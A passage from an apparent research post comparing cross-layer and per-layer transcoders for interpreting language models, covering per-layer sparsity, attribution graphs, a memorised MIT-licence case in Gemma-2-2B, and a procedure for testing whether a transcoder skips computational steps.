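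This may explain why another reader's early attempt to use separate lengths, while training cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3, made little difference to how L0 was spread over the layers. The decoder lengths also varied more, which made $c$ harder to set. Applying the tanh to each layer's decoder vector before adding them up would give both options a penalty of 0.76 in this example, but there appears to be no published test of that version.

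Lange and colleagues suggest three other changes. Training could penalise large differences in L0 between layers, but this might force features into layers that do little. It could also reward features that follow the activity of the model's neurons. The third change would let each feature write only to the nearest few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers, including the feature's own, would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to 390, so training would take less compute. A feature could still skip a step within its five layers, but it could not jump from the first layer to the last.

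### Evidence from language models

If early features perform extra computation, more of them should be active. Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small, using 100 million tokens of OpenWebText and about 10,000 features per layer. They trained the per-layer transcoders jointly with one summed loss. For both kinds, they tuned L0, the average number of active features per token, to around 12–15 per layer. In the cross-layer transcoder, L0 was often more than three times as high in layer 0 as in later layers, while in the per-layer transcoders it was similar in every layer. The difference therefore seems to come from the ability to write across layers, not from the activations themselves.

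The pattern is different in a larger model. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained cross-layer transcoders on the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base. The layers share a budget of 360 active features per token, and training determines how they divide it. The middle of the model received the most, peaking at 14.4 features in layer 16. Layer 3 received 13.8 and the last layer 0.9. A JumpReLU transcoder also peaked in layer 16, with between 1.4 and 28.5 active features per layer.

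Middle layers are also the hardest to reconstruct. When every layer had to use 10 features, the transcoder failed to explain over 40% of the variance in layers 15 to 19, but only about 5–12% in the first few. L0 can therefore be uneven just because some layers are harder to reconstruct than others. But the first layers received more features than their low error would suggest. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to features being able to write to later layers with little penalty, as Lange and colleagues had argued. For the same reason, the last layers received few features of their own even though they weren't all easy to reconstruct.

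Lange and colleagues also measured which layers contribute to the answer in attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B. If $E_\ell$ is the set of positive edges from features in layer $\ell$, and $w_e$ is the weight of an edge, the share contributed by layers 0 to $n$ is

$$C(n) = \frac{\sum_{\ell \le n}\sum_{e \in E_\ell} w_e}{\sum_{\ell}\sum_{e \in E_\ell} w_e}$$

This share grew roughly linearly from the first layer to the last with per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1 with a cross-layer transcoder. The prompts were an equal mix of memorised texts, hand-written prompts and sentences from the internet. The sample size is uncertain because Lange and colleagues report 60 prompts in the text and 45 in a figure caption.

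This result is weaker evidence of skipped steps than it looks, because merging copies of the same feature across layers would also shift the curve. Suppose that ten layers each have a "Copenhagen" feature that contributes 1 to the answer. With per-layer transcoders, the share rises by a tenth at each layer. If one layer 1 feature writes to all ten layers instead, the full contribution of 10 is attributed to layer 1, although no distinct step is missing. The two transcoders also came from different groups, so other differences in training may have affected the result.

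*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a preliminary result for cross-layer transcoders of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. The paper takes this as a sign that the cross-layer connections aren't faithful. But a feature that correctly summarises what neurons in several layers compute might also not resemble any one of them.

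### Two explanations of a memorised licence

Gemma-2-2B has memorised the MIT licence, a short software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts " sell" with almost 100% probability. Lange and colleagues traced this prediction with both kinds of transcoder and got very different explanations.

| | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Main features behind the answer | One group promotes "sell", "sold", "selling" and "sale"; another promotes present-tense verbs | One feature promotes forms of "sell"; another is active on every comma in the list |
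| What feeds them | The verbs in the list, and features for "and/or", software licences and legal text; also some direct links from the licence's tokens | Mostly features in layers 0 and 1 that identify a token or are active on almost any text |
| Suggested explanation | General language rules, with a memorised correction | Memorisation alone |

In the per-layer account, the model would continue a list of verbs with another verb in any text. A general circuit also recognises the licence context and promotes words related to selling. The direct links from the licence's tokens then add enough to make " sell" nearly certain. In the cross-layer account, early token features lead almost directly to the answer, and there is no group for present-tense verbs. Someone who saw only the cross-layer graph would conclude that general grammar plays little part.

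Lange and colleagues tested whether the verb features are general. A language model wrote 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 controls without them. The features activated where expected in 11 of the 20 prompts and didn't activate in any of the controls. So they aren't specific to the licence, but "present-tense verb in a list" may be too broad a label because they missed almost half of the lists. Zero activations in 20 controls is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 14%.

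They then steered two of the verb features, one in layer 22 and one in layer 25, with a strength of −0.7, and the model predicted " selling" instead of " sell". On an invented licence that also contained a list of verbs, the same intervention shifted the prediction towards forms such as "publishing", "printing" and "licensing".

Lange and colleagues argue that a transcoder could reasonably fold the verb features into a licence feature if the verb features were active only on the licence. Because the verb features also work in other texts, leaving them out removes a step that the model seems to use. The steering results support part of this argument by showing that the direction affects the verb's form in more than one text. But layer 25 is the model's last, and layer 22 is close to it, so much of the effect probably comes from the decoder vectors changing the logits directly. Steering doesn't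 show that the original MLP detects the list of verbs in the way the per-layer graph suggests.

### Which explanation to believe

The most serious objection is that nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma-2-2B. Lange and colleagues accept that the model may use a shallow lookup for the licence, in which case the cross-layer transcoder is right and the per-layer ones show intermediate steps that don't exist. This is a realistic possibility because many per-layer features don't recur under another seed and match the MLP's Jacobian poorly. The toy model can't settle the question because it has only 16 inputs. A real model has vastly more, and a lookup table for them might need too many features to be worthwhile.

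Another reader objected that the licence case may show only that this transcoder missed a feature. Lange and colleagues replied that this is their point, because the training loss rewards transcoders for missing features in the middle layers. However, any dictionary of limited size misses some features, so one missing group is weak evidence of a systematic bias. Comparing many prompts, with transcoders of the same size and sparsity, would be more convincing. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version still calls the evidence from real language models preliminary and reports no further experiments.

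Cross-layer transcoders score better than per-layer transcoders on standard measures of circuits. In a review of circuit research, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that cross-layer transcoders generally had higher replacement scores, even with the same number of parameters. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that comes from the prompt without passing through an error node. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders.

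The replacement score can't detect skipped steps. In the Boolean toy model, the cross-layer transcoder reconstructs everything perfectly, so no path in its graph passes through error, and it would get the maximum score of 1 whether or not it skips steps. In Cross-Layer TopK, sharing one budget across layers raised the replacement score from 0.577, with a fixed budget per layer, to 0.617. That improvement is useful, but it doesn't show whether the graphs skip steps.

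Perturbation tests are more relevant. Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in the original model and in a replacement model built for a single prompt, then compared the effects. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. An edge from an early token feature to the answer spans many layers, so it needs more checking than an edge between neighbouring layers.

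Still, a direct path may accurately reflect what the model does. For the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", a graph for Gemma-2-2B shows "Texas" features that lead to "say Austin" features, as well as direct paths from "Dallas" to "Austin". The two cities often occur together in text, so the model may well have learned both routes. In such a case, the question is how much of the answer depends on each route.

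### How to check a direct path

1. Build graphs for the same prompt with both kinds of transcoder, at similar sparsity if possible. First group chains of features with the same meaning, such as the "Copenhagen" features, because merging those is usually harmless. Then list any intermediate features that appear only in the per-layer graph.
2. Test these features on other prompts. A feature that is active in many contexts, like the one for lists of verbs, is more likely to be a separate step than one that is active only on the memorised text.
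3. Compare L0 by layer in the two kinds of transcoder, and look for layers where the cross-layer transcoder has almost no active features. If ablating the original MLP in such a layer changes the answer, the transcoder may have assigned that layer's work to earlier features. A high L0 in early layers is weaker evidence. The reconstruction error under a fixed number of features per layer shows how much of the unevenness comes from difficulty.
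4. Ablate the connection between the suspected steps in the original model. Subtract the intermediate feature's contribution from what the later layer reads, but leave it in the residual stream otherwise. Repeat this with a random vector of the same length as a control.

The last step is the most informative, because it doesn't depend on the cross-layer transcoder being right. Removing the feature everywhere would be less useful, since the answer could change just because the feature writes directly to the logits. If several later layers read the feature, we should subtract it from the input of each.

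| Effect on the answer | What the later layer writes | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | A different direction, as from "Copenhagen" to "Denmark" | A separate step that the graph should include |
| Large | Nearly the same direction | Amplification, which the graph can usually merge |
| Small | Either | The direct path may be enough, or another route may compensate |

Lange and colleagues suggest that breaking the connection should leave the behaviour intact in true cross-layer superposition. This is true if the layers work independently, but not if each layer strengthens what it receives from the previous one, so the direction is worth checking too.

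For the MIT licence, there is little left to ablate after layers 22 and 25, so testing what comes before them makes more sense. We could change the list to "publishing, distributing, sublicensing, and/or" and see whether the original MLP in layer 22 still writes in the direction of the present-tense feature. If it writes much less in that direction and the model predicts " selling", the grammar of the list matters, as the per-layer graph suggests. If the model still predicts " sell", the explanation based on memorised tokens becomes more plausible.
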